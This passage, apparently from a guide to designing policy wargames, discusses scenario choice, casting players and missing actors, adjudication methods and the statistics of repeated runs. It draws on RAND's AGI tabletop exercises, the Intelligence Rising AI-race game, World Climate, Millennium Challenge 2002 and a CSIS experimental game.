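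The players heard two important claims and had to act without knowing whether either was true. They disagreed in all three of the ways included in the definition of deep uncertainty: about how the system works (does the first country to reach AGI keep its lead?), about what was likely (can China do this in a year?) and about values (how much of a lead is worth giving up for safety?). Predd and colleagues report that the recommendations depended on a few such judgements.

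| What players had to judge | How it affected their recommendations |
|---|---|
| Whether the technical claims were true | Players wanted the government to be able to assess advanced AI at home and abroad |
| Whether the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | Those who thought so favoured a more aggressive response and took more seriously options that could make a crisis with China more dangerous |
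| Whether falling behind China or unsafe AI was the greater threat | Some wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while others would have given up some advantage to reach an understanding with China |
| How much time was left, which depended on what a player meant by AGI | Players who wanted an aggressive response would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures |

A probability range for when AGI will arrive would have helped with only the last of these judgements, and only if the players had agreed on a definition of AGI.

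The second turn works well because the new problem comes from an unexpected source, an American company. After spending the first turn on how to slow or outrun China, players have to decide whether to believe the company and help it. This raises questions that the Chinese programme alone might not have, such as what holds AI companies back. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

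Players wanted better ways to check technical claims, which is unsurprising because the scenario consists largely of two claims they could not check. The split over China is more informative, since the same briefing led some players towards a race and others towards an agreement. The split doesn't show which side was right or how common each view is among officials.

### Choices that cost something

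A two-hour exercise can show officials a question they had not considered, but it leaves little time for them to deal with the consequences of their answers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, told Congress about a war exercise in which participants had time for only two quick moves, covering the first six days of the war. CNAS ran it once and treated the results as preliminary, particularly on economic warfare and on a long war, since six days can reveal little about either. Longer exercises can cover more. The Canadian think tank CIGI and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a full-day event on AI, which is the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. For a systematic comparison, RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* calls for a preparation session and then one or two days with 12 to 24 people.

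Senior people can rarely spare a day, so the designer may have to choose between an hour or two with them and a much longer session with their juniors. Juniors have more time to learn the details, but Weuve and colleagues observe that players with junior jobs tend to concentrate on tactics and overlook the strategic effects. Their play may give a misleading picture of what a cabinet would do. If the aim is to change how decision-makers see a problem, a short session with them is usually more useful.

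A sponsor can also use both groups in sequence. RAND ran its 1995 exercise with its own staff, then with experts and retired officers, then with two-star officers and company vice-presidents, and only later with four-star officers, assistant secretaries and chief executives. The scenario changed along the way, so the busiest people received the most polished version. The Sigma games on Vietnam instead put a working group and top officials into the same game.

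Designers also choose whether to describe one future in detail or several in outline. *AI 2027*, a published story about the development of AI, takes the detailed approach. Its writers found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they tried to be concrete and quantitative, while admitting that they were showing one of many possible futures. The story has two endings and aims for predictive accuracy, a higher standard than an exercise needs. The think tank Centre for Future Generations instead built five scenarios, each with two possible endings. The scenarios vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it.

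Detail helps players to act, because a minister can respond to a company's letter more easily than to "rapid progress". It also makes the future it describes seem more likely than it is. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Reacting to Major Space Events on the Moon and in Cislunar Space* describes an exercise that combined some detail with some variety by taking a simulated National Space Council through six scenarios. RAND varies the scenario between sessions instead, so its analysts see nine scenarios, but a player who attends once sees only one. For a half-day game, one future with a good second turn is probably the better choice, as long as the facilitator says at the start that others were possible. Several short scenarios are more useful to a sponsor who already has a plan and wants to know where it fails.

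Designers also have to decide how strange the events should be. RAND's team faced this question in 1995, when few senior officials had thought about attacks on banks or telephone networks. It considered four settings: a crisis in the Persian Gulf, a Chinese move against Taiwan, crime gangs smuggling nuclear material out of Russia, and a revolution in Mexico. The team soon narrowed the choice to the Gulf and China. The Gulf was familiar to the players, and RAND could reuse a structure it had tested in earlier exercises. A China scenario would have raised the threat of nuclear war and tempted players to discuss American cyberattacks, which the sponsor wanted to avoid.

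The designers put unfamiliar weapons into a familiar war. As the scenario went on, they added more attacks on information systems and reduced the conventional fighting. Molander and colleagues admit that they deliberately packed the most severe versions of the threats they had found into a short period. This is a fair way to draw attention to a neglected danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is, and a facilitator should tell players so.

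The second turn can follow a script or grow out of the players' decisions. *Exercise Descriptions*, from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, allows both in games, where the organisers may write the consequences beforehand or decide them during play. RAND scripts the second turn of its AGI exercises. The advantage, as in the 1993 argument against two-sided games, is that analysts can compare what the groups do if every group meets the same events. Even so, RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which made the comparison slightly less exact. With a script, however, the players' first decision has no effect on what happens next, so by Rex Brynen's test the exercise is a structured discussion and not a game.

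Designers who let play determine how the scenario unfolds can still find patterns if they run enough games. In Intelligence Rising, players act as states and AI developers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of it over four years and report recurring lessons, such as that races to build AI are destabilising. But these lessons come from the experience of the people who ran the games, and no two groups faced quite the same situation.

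Scripted events do the least harm when the players could not have controlled them. In Two Moonshots, the company might well ask for help whatever the committee recommended about China. The town upstream will raise its bank whether or not the council raises its own. If the second turn would make no sense after some of the likely first decisions, the designer should write two or three versions and let the facilitator choose between them.

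### Signs of a faulty scenario

Players sometimes spend the first half hour arguing that the situation could never happen, usually because the designer has stated something disputed as a fact. If the briefing for Two Moonshots had announced that China would have AGI in a year, players who thought this impossible would have had to argue with the organisers. Instead, the scenario presents this as a Chinese Communist Party plan described in intelligence reports. Players' doubts then become part of the game, and they have to say what the president should do about a programme that may fail. Sometimes players are right that a scenario is implausible, and a trial with sceptical colleagues is an easy way to find out.

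A briefing can also give away the answer. The signs are that everyone agrees within a few minutes, group after group picks the same option, or one option is plainly better written than the others. Weuve and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the designers have arranged the outcome, perhaps unintentionally, and a player who really tries to win breaks the game.

A scenario seems to work better when it divides the players, as RAND's session of 3 June 1995 did. Seven teams worked on the same crisis and then discussed what the government should do. One question was whether to create a protected core of networks that would keep the country running during an attack. Team B thought it neither feasible nor affordable, while Team C thought it necessary and wanted the Defense Department to take charge of it. Before inviting anyone senior, a designer can try the scenario on colleagues to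 see whether they split in this way. If they all agree, the designer can ask someone to rewrite each rejected option as its strongest supporter would put it.

A scenario about deep uncertainty should take players to a point where existing procedures don't cover the situation or contradict each other. If the river town has a rule for when to raise the bank, for instance, the designer could let the river reach the trigger level in the same month that a court stops the council from using the land. Without such a point, the exercise may only test whether players remember the rules. They quote the emergency plan, ask which agency has the lead and wait for the person who knows the manual to speak. Conventional tabletop exercises can easily have this problem because they are based on existing plans, which is right for a hospital rehearsing an evacuation. CISA (2021) defines a tabletop as a discussion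 of a scripted scenario "based on current applicable policies, plans, and procedures", and FEMA expects players in its more advanced tabletops to refer to established plans for guidance.

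## Choosing players and finding missing actors

How a scenario develops depends on who takes part. Three games about advanced AI have quite different casts. In RAND's Two Moonshots, the players are all American officials, and China appears only in the briefing. In *No Man's Land*, from the investment firm Lux Capital, eight players hold leading positions in American AI companies, politics and the defence sector. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play governments and two play large technology companies.

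In Two Moonshots, players can argue about what China would accept, but nobody plays China. In No Man's Land, players have to trade safety research against new capabilities, and productivity against jobs, but nobody plays a foreign government. Intelligence Rising includes a Chinese government but no unions, insurers or voters.

Having a person play an actor leaves that actor's choice open during the game, whereas scripting the choice settles it in advance. If the river town's designer scripts the future council's vote as a yes, the game could run fifty times without anyone discovering the staged plan's main weakness. The council would then be a missing actor, meaning a person or body whose choices would shape the outcome but whom the plan or the exercise leaves out.

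### Deciding who gets a seat

The designer of the river town's game can list the possible actors in an afternoon. The designer starts with the decision in the game, whether to raise the bank this year, and lists everyone who could block it, speed it up or change what it achieves. It helps to ask who has to sign, who pays, and who could sue or act first, instead of going by job titles. There are usually more actors than players, so the designer then decides which actors the players will represent, which the facilitator will handle and which to leave out.

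| Actor | What it could do | Who handles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | Refuse to raise the bank | Four players | Their votes are the main unknown |
| Families on the reserved land | Sue, or campaign against the council | One player | Their price for leaving depends on what the council offers |
| Largest home insurer | Stop covering houses behind the old bank | One player | Its decision could change the council's vote |
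| Town upstream | Raise its own bank | Facilitator, as news in the second turn | It makes one move, whatever the council does |
| Court | Stop the council from using the land | Facilitator, from a written rule | Only a few rulings are possible |
| National government | Pay part of the cost | Nobody | The game assumes that today's grants continue |
| Building firms | Delay the work | Nobody | Any delay would come after the vote |

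A person should play any actor whose choice is uncertain and depends on what the others do. The facilitator can manage actors who make a single move or follow a known rule.

Leaving an actor out means assuming something about it, so the designer should write down the assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. For the national government, the note could be: "We assume it pays for half of the bank. If it pays nothing, the council may refuse the bank because it can't afford it." These notes belong in the after-action report, so readers know which assumptions the players had no chance to test.

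The designer should review the list of roles after each run. If every group of players ignores the insurer, the facilitator can play the insurer instead. If three groups in a row ask what the national government will pay, someone should play the national government. Changing the roles makes runs harder to compare, so analysts who want to compare them can keep the same roles for a batch of runs and revise them between batches. The river town only wants to understand its problem, so it can change the roles after every run.

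Adding a seat for everyone is impractical because each extra player leaves the others less time to speak. In a two-hour session with sixteen people, the most that RAND invites to its AGI exercises, each person's equal share is seven and a half minutes, even if the facilitator never speaks. Most games of Intelligence Rising had 8 to 12 participants, in teams of two or three.

Organisers also have to decide who plays each role. According to Smith and colleagues, RAND selects participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and asks some groups to answer as themselves instead of playing officials. An insurer who plays an insurer knows which clauses matter but may feel bound to defend the firm's public position. A flood engineer in the same role will get details wrong, but has to work out what the town's plan would cost somebody else. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising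 thought playing other actors gave people a better grasp of those actors' motives and limits. If the town wants its officials to see the problem differently, it should have some of them play other actors.

### Signs that somebody is missing

Even a careful list will leave someone out, and some of the gaps become visible only during play.

If players keep asking for something nobody at the table controls, an actor may be missing. Across the six runs of Two Moonshots, Girven found that players often wanted better ways to engage the leading AI companies, which had no seat. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises likewise wanted AI expertise and network data that private companies mostly held. RAND reasonably lists such requests as capabilities for the government to develop, but some could be met by talking to someone absent from the game. With an AI executive in the room, players could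 have asked for the data and heard what the company wanted in return. To distinguish a missing actor from a missing capability, the facilitator can ask who has the thing now. If players name a company, the designer should consider giving it a seat, and if nobody has it, the players have identified a capability that does not yet exist.

A plan may also depend on the consent of a body that no player represents. Some of the Two Moonshots players whom Predd and colleagues describe favoured an understanding with China, but nobody played China, so nobody could refuse or ask for something in return. Those who preferred an aggressive response had a similar problem at home, because they would have had to bypass normal procedures, which are often how Congress, the courts and other agencies give or refuse consent. A facilitator who hears "we'd get Congress to agree" should write down "Congress" and,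 if there is time, ask somebody to play a sceptical committee chair for five minutes.

The remaining sign of a missing actor is that the facilitator keeps inventing the same party's reactions. This is the easiest sign for the facilitator to notice. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators did this for Congress. When the American government team tried to nationalise an AI company, they made the attempt harder than it was for the Chinese team, sometimes by requiring a check that represented opposition in Congress or a contest that represented the company's legal challenge. They also used a dice roll for American elections, adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, and introduced start-ups as sudden shocks.

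Writing a rule for something that people keep improvising makes it consistent between runs and requires one fewer player. In Intelligence Rising, computing power became so contentious that the designers added a mechanism for it after a participant asked. But a rule for Congress depends on someone's guess about how Congress behaves. If that guess matters to the outcome, it is better to have a person play Congress, because a person can sometimes surprise everyone.

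These signs reveal only actors that someone at the table thinks to mention, so it helps to show the cast list to a few people outside the sponsor's profession before the first run.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began Intelligence Rising as a free-form role-play in 2017 and gave it fixed rules in 2019. They wanted to explore how AI might develop and to make people aware of its catastrophic risks. Some teams play the governments of the United States and China, and others play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu.

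Each turn represents two years. A team may take up to two policy actions of its own invention, and it divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and they may keep actions secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Research moves up a four-level "technology tree" towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

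Gruetzemacher and colleagues first posted their study of the game in October 2024. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The evidence comes from three facilitators who helped create the game and co-wrote the study. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, led a structured elicitation, a step-by-step procedure for drawing out and combining people's judgements. The group agreed to ask what policymakers need to know, which storylines recurred and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Saeri reminded each facilitator of the games for which they had filled in a report form. Each facilitator then listed answers alone, and the three grouped all the answers on a shared virtual board.

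They found twelve recurring patterns, and each relied partly on something in the game's design.

| What recurred | Part of the design behind it |
|---|---|
| Teams spy, launch cyberattacks and deceive one another | Secret actions and a score for cyber power |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the last turn | Rules for research progress, with a separate safety roll for each team |
| Companies race, and put off safety work until late | Victory conditions and competition for researchers |
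| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions and power scores |
| Teams split into an American and a Chinese bloc | Government and company teams from the two countries |
| Taiwan comes up often but seldom decides the game | A score for military power, and dependence on chips |
| Cooperation is hard, and teams break agreements | An optional secret choice to comply or defect |
| Government policy is slow, and stability falls | New problems with each advance in AI, and a stability score |
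| American elections interrupt long-term strategy | An election every two turns |
| The American government and companies argue over autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons on the technology tree |
| Teams hoard talent and computing power | A score for research capacity |
| Cutting the chip supply slows AI but does not stop it | Actions that lower another team's research capacity |

The rules made cyberattacks available, so it isn't surprising that players used them. It is more interesting that the players in the Chinese government and company teams often sat at one table and planned together, although nobody had told them to. It is also interesting that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the chance to wait in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI safety and had often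 argued for it when playing companies.

The evidence depends heavily on memory. Facilitators completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter. By the time of the study, the earliest games were nearly four years old. A facilitator is more likely to remember a game that ended in nuclear war than one in which the teams were still negotiating when the session ended. The study describes how often most patterns occurred only with phrases such as "most games" or "quite a few games", so readers can't compare how common they were. The three sets of memories also aren't independent, because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons while the games were going on.

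Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit these weaknesses, and also that facilitators who design a game may push its story in a particular direction. Their design clearly influenced at least one pattern, because they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Government players could have acted early and mostly didn't, which is of some interest, but the designers had already decided that waiting would cause problems. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it could be quick, and were surprised when the real pace came closer to the game's than to their own estimates.

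The designers chose the game's teams based on an early experiment. In the free-form version, they tried other teams and found that actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few actions available and hardly affected the outcome. That is a reason to leave them out of a game about who reaches the most advanced AI first. It is weaker evidence that they don't matter in the world, because a game about competing in research gives other actors little to do. For example, a union can stop a port from using a powerful AI system even though it can't build one.

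### RAND's games with business and civil society

RAND's later games give people from business and civil society a larger role. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with participants from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios were "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, players took the parts of business and civil society leaders, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

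Players in nearly all 26 games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and a main conclusion is that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. Players also worried about the legitimacy of institutions. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, some players on government teams were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

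The recommendations also differed from those of RAND's games with government roles, whose players mainly wanted the state to have ways to check technical claims, plans for a crisis and access to the companies' expertise. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to set out what others could do under existing law. Large buyers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of their business. Employers, unions and charities could plan for retraining. Smaller firms could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it and ensuring that a person can override it where the consequences are serious. Officials playing officials might have thought of some of these steps, but they could not have promised that anyone would take them.

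It is unclear how much of the difference came from the players, because RAND changed the scenario as well. A game called Economic Crisis will lead to discussion of jobs whoever plays it. A fairer test would change only the players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. If RAND ran the same scenario with a hospital manager, a vaccine maker and an AI executive added to each group, comparing the two sets of reports would show much more clearly what the added players contribute.

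RAND's evidence is better in one respect, because dedicated notetakers record each session, while the Intelligence Rising study relied largely on the facilitators' recollections. But RAND's games were shorter. Their two-hour format leaves room for two rounds of discussion, while Intelligence Rising games averaged more than four and a half hours, long enough for teams to make promises and break them. RAND's 26 games are therefore a better record of what people feared and wanted, while Intelligence Rising is more useful for learning how rivals treat one another over several turns.

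### Experts, officials and other players

Sponsors like to invite senior experts, partly because a report that lists them carries more weight. It is still an open question whether they decide differently in a wargame from other players, according to Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*. He also names sample bias as a standing weakness of traditional wargames.

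His team's game about nuclear conflict, SIGNAL, suggests how to settle it. Three players run invented countries called Orange, Purple and Green. The game exists as a board game and online, and the team designed it to collect data for statistical analysis. A game that many people can play under the same rules would let researchers compare officials with members of the public directly.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players with technical AI backgrounds tended to concentrate on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. As participants became more knowledgeable about AI over the years, games tended to focus more on the harder problems of racing and coordination. These are impressions of what players paid attention to. Every team refused to delay deployment, which suggests that knowledge may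 have less effect on what players do once they have a role and a rival.

The evidence on seniority is also weak. Weuve, Perla and colleagues observed that people in junior jobs concentrate on tactics, but they were describing how games go wrong and did not compare matched groups of junior and senior players.

This uncertainty hardly matters when the aim is to change how the players themselves see a problem, as it is for many sponsors. It matters when a report presents the players' choices as a guide to what some other group would do. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom worry about or work on AI risk. At least one actor championed AI safety in almost every game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the players' own views.

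### Playing an adversary

Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe or the United States, and they were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The facilitators could not tell whether confident players were more accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

The study nevertheless contains some firm findings about China. In the games, the Chinese team was usually more consistent and predictable than the American one, and it gave more priority to safe AI. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may be right, but the games provide little support for these conclusions. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 34 took place in Europe or the United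 States. The facilitators mostly saw how Western players, many of them already concerned about AI safety, imagined a Chinese government would behave.

Players also lack most of what shapes a real adversary's decisions, such as secret information, rivals at home, a history with the other side and the prospect of suffering for a mistake for years. They have only a page of instructions and a few hours to play. The designer's victory conditions replace national interests, and the consequences end with the last turn. In Intelligence Rising, broken agreements and attacks tended to come near the end, perhaps partly because a team that cheats on the final turn faces no retaliation. But real governments might also break agreements and attack if they believed that the first country to build a powerful enough AI would win for good.

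Designers can reduce the problem but not solve it. A role sheet for an adversary should cover what the leadership fears at home as well as what it wants abroad, and someone who has lived in the country or negotiated with it should check the sheet. Two people can play the same adversary in separate runs, and if they make opposite choices, the organisers learn how much depended on the player. Whether the stand-in is a person or, as in some newer games, an AI system, its moves show only what an adversary could do, and the players then have to decide whether their plan would still work. The river town has an easier option than a defence ministry, because it can invite a councillor from the town upstream to play that town's part instead of scripting the news from there.

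## Running the turns and deciding what happens

Once the councillors in the river town's game have voted, somebody has to decide what the river does next, a step called adjudication. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on what makes a wargame valid, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player, not a neutral controller, because the adjudicator decides what is real for everyone else. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes up his argument and describes an old disagreement about how much freedom adjudicators should have. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* looked up results in tables and rolled dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow. Both approaches are still in use.

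Suppose the council votes to raise the bank by half a metre instead of a full metre to save money. The adjudicator then has to decide whether the river comes over the bank during the ten years the turn covers. Adjudicators commonly decide this in one of four ways, each of which gives the players a different impression of how uncertain the result was.

### Four ways to decide

The quickest way to decide what happens is to ask an expert. The town's engineer hears the players' decision and rules that the river tops the bank in year seven and floods forty houses. The engineer can allow for things that no rulebook covers, such as a promise to clear the drainage ditches. But the engineer may have given the flood a one-in-three chance, while the players hear only that it happened. Another engineer might have ruled the other way. Weuve and colleagues warn that umpires lose track of their own assumptions,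 and they advise recording the main ones behind each ruling. It also helps if the expert states the odds before giving the result.

The designer can instead write a rule before play and use dice. For example, a bank raised by a full metre might fail on a 1 on a ten-sided die, and a bank raised by half a metre on anything from 1 to 4. The facilitator rolls a 6, and the bank holds. Everyone can see the risk the council took and how easily the result could have been different, and every group that plays faces the same odds. However, "four in ten" was the designer's guess, and the roll can make it feel like a fact about the river. The rules can also dominate the session. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that strictly rule-based games in one of the college's courses had mixed results. As a compromise, many games use the rule to produce a provisional result,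 which the lead adjudicator may change, preferably with a stated reason.

In a matrix game, the players argue about what will happen. A councillor says the bank will hold because the river has rarely been that high. The player acting for the insurer replies that the new bank upstream will send more water down. Tom Mouat, who wrote a handbook on matrix games, usually settles such arguments in professional games by having each person write down an estimate of the odds alone. Everyone then reveals their estimates at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, he takes the median (the middle value), so that one wild guess has little effect. Suppose the seven people in the town's game put the chance that the bank holds at 30%, 40%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 80%. The median is 60%, so the bank holds if a ten-sided die shows 6 or less.

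Mouat also records the spread of the estimates, which he considers a finding. The facilitator of the town's game should ask the players who wrote 30% and 80% to explain their estimates, since they may have different ideas of how the river works. None of the other methods reveals such a disagreement as directly. But this method takes time, and a fluent talker can sway the group. Voting also doesn't make up for the seven players' lack of knowledge about rivers, so the 60% measures only their opinion.

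The remaining option is to use a computer model. Suppose the raised bank protects the town up to 6 metres. On the steady-rainfall view, the river's highest level each year averages 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the levels follow a bell curve, the water passes 6 metres in about 2% of years, which gives a 21% chance of at least one flood in ten years. If the storm-track view adds a metre to the average, the yearly chance rises to 16% and the ten-year chance to 82%. The calculation is fast and consistent, and anyone can check it. But the largest uncertainty is which model is right, and whoever chose the model settled that before the players arrived. The simplest remedy is to run both models and show the players both results.

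Computer assistance may also change how people play. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites Emery (2021), who found that computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

One game can use several methods. The river town game could use models for the water, have players argue about how the residents would react, and let the facilitator rule on small matters to keep the game moving. Whatever the method, players need to hear why a result happened. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among practitioners that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost.

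### World Climate, round by round

World Climate, a role-play about climate negotiations, shows how a model can determine outcomes without dominating the exercise. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018), which also reports a survey of more than 2,000 players, describes the procedure. The players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation receives a briefing memo, and the facilitator, playing a senior UN official, asks them to agree on a plan that keeps warming well below 2 °C by 2100.

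The delegations then negotiate face to face. Each decides when its fossil fuel emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and by what percentage a year. It also decides how much forest to protect or plant, and how much money to give to or request from a UN climate fund. The round ends with a short speech from each delegation. The facilitator types the pledges into a climate model called C-ROADS, which calculates the results in about a second.

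Rooney-Varga and colleagues have always seen the first pledges fall short. These pledges often resemble the real ones under the Paris Agreement, which lead to warming of about 3.3 °C. Players are often surprised and ask why their efforts achieved so little. The facilitator uses the model to explain that carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bath. If the tap runs at ten litres a minute and the drain removes five, turning the tap down to eight only makes the bath fill more slowly. The facilitator also shows what that much warming could do, for example with maps of flooded coastal cities. The delegations then negotiate a second time, and a third if the schedule allows, and see the result after each round.

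Using a model to work out the results works partly because nobody at the table decides that the pledges were too small. When the person running the session also plays the UN official, players might otherwise suspect that the failure was planned. The model also calculates how quantities build up over time, which even highly educated adults struggle to predict. The players still decide what each country will give up and what it wants in return.

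Players can also change the model's assumptions, such as how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, and run the same pledges again. A facilitator who does this once or twice can show players how much the projected warming depends on the physics and how much on their pledges. The model still leaves out a large uncertainty, which is whether governments will keep their pledges. It calculates warming from the emissions players enter, so every government in effect keeps its pledge until 2100. The facilitator could ask each delegation which of the others it expects to break its pledge, then enter the weaker figures. The Sustainable Delta Game, which New Zealand officials played before adopting staged flood plans, also uses a model to calculate the consequences of players' decisions.

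### When the organisers overrule the result

Organisers who dislike a result can usually change it. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest joint experiment the American armed forces had ever held. Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 personnel. US Joint Forces Command ran it over three weeks, with both real and simulated forces, to assess new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. In a scenario set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 played the United States. A Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed enemy widely understood to be Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said beforehand that this was free play and that Red could win.

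For *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officials involved. Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft and with speedboats full of explosives. Nineteen American ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

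This left Kernan with a problem, because real troops were waiting to carry out a landing and he had them for only 36 hours. He told the control group, which ran the exercise, to refloat the ships. Blue then applied what it had learned and fended off later attacks. When the landing came, the controllers forbade Red to fire on the troop transports and told it to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who replied that Red was playing out of character. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander.

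Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes how ship losses were decided. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare worked out the losses from the simulated missile hits, and later took one cruiser off the list after finding that a fault in the linked computer models had stopped Blue from shooting down some missiles. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the control group based its numbers on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. He also reports that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy could have owned by then, and that from 29 July the exercise director was giving Red's forces orders.

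The officials rejected the charge of rigging. Kernan said the exercise had never been about winning or losing, though he regretted having used the words "free play". His deputy denied that anyone had rigged the results, and the command said it had validated all eleven of its main concepts. Zenko thinks the usual story relies too heavily on Van Riper, who already distrusted the new concepts and set out to show that they would fail. Zenko blames much of the trouble on demands from Congress, misunderstandings about the objectives and unclear lines of authority. The Blue commander, B. B. Bell, said that Van Riper had done exactly what a Red team should do and that everyone had learned from it.

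The command's own account supports Van Riper's main point. The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far, but acknowledges, in a passage Zenko quotes, that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted" and Blue was sure to win.

Kernan had a good reason to refloat the ships, because thousands of people had come to practise a landing, but it was a mistake to treat what followed as evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the exercise's air commander credited stealth aircraft with breaking through Red's air defences. That claim is hard to assess because the controllers had ordered those defences into the open. An organiser who has to continue after a decisive result can record it, announce that a second run is starting from an earlier point, and report both runs. If the river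 town floods in the first turn, the facilitator can say, "That is how this run ended. Now let's go back and see what would have happened if the bank had held."

### What repeated runs can establish

Organisers have to play a game repeatedly to learn how often an outcome happens, and a few runs can easily miss an unlikely one. If an outcome has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An outcome with a 10% chance per run has only a 34% chance of appearing at least once in four runs.

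An outcome that never appears in n runs may still be fairly common. The usual measure of how common it could be is a 95% upper limit, the frequency at which the outcome would be absent from all n runs only 5% of the time. This limit equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 10% outcome at least once | 95% upper limit if the outcome never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
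| 4 | 34% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 26 | 94% | 11% |
| 52 | more than 99% | 6% |

RAND's report on Two Moonshots covers six runs, so a recommendation that none of the six groups made could still come from up to 39% of such groups. In Intelligence Rising, every team refused to delay the most advanced AI for the sake of safety. About forty independent games with that result would put the upper limit on how often teams choose a delay at roughly 7%, which would be a solid result about the game. The real games were less independent, though, because they shared a few facilitators and many like-minded players.

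All of these are frequencies within the game, and running it more times does not make them estimates of real-world frequencies. If the river town's designer rules that the half-metre bank fails on a roll of 1 to 4, a thousand runs will produce about 400 failures. That result would precisely reflect the designer's rule but give the organisers no information about the river. Victory conditions, the choice of players and the facilitator's habits can affect outcomes in the same way, though less obviously. Repeated runs are most useful for comparing versions of the same game, where most of these features stay the same.

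### Games built as experiments

Some researchers design games to make such comparisons. They change one thing, keep the rest identical and assign players to the versions at random. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two such games from early 2023. They tested whether knowing more about a rival's use of AI makes a difference in a nuclear crisis. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State, whose ally Orange State was in a dispute with the nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would bring in fewer opinions about real ones.

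The organisers divided the players at random between two rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals. One group also had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were unknown to the other. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and the economy. In the second, Purple fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four of Green's advisers. In the third, Purple made much larger attacks, including strikes on Green's satellites, radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players had to choose military responses and rate the risk of nuclear escalation.

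Purple did all of this whatever the players chose, because CSIS had fixed its moves in advance. Wargamers call this a "1.5-sided" game. As with RAND's scripted second turns, every group faces the same events, so a difference between the two rooms is more likely to come from the intelligence estimate. But players' attempts to calm the crisis could have no effect. The game could show what players chose in a worsening crisis but not whether their choices would have made it worse.

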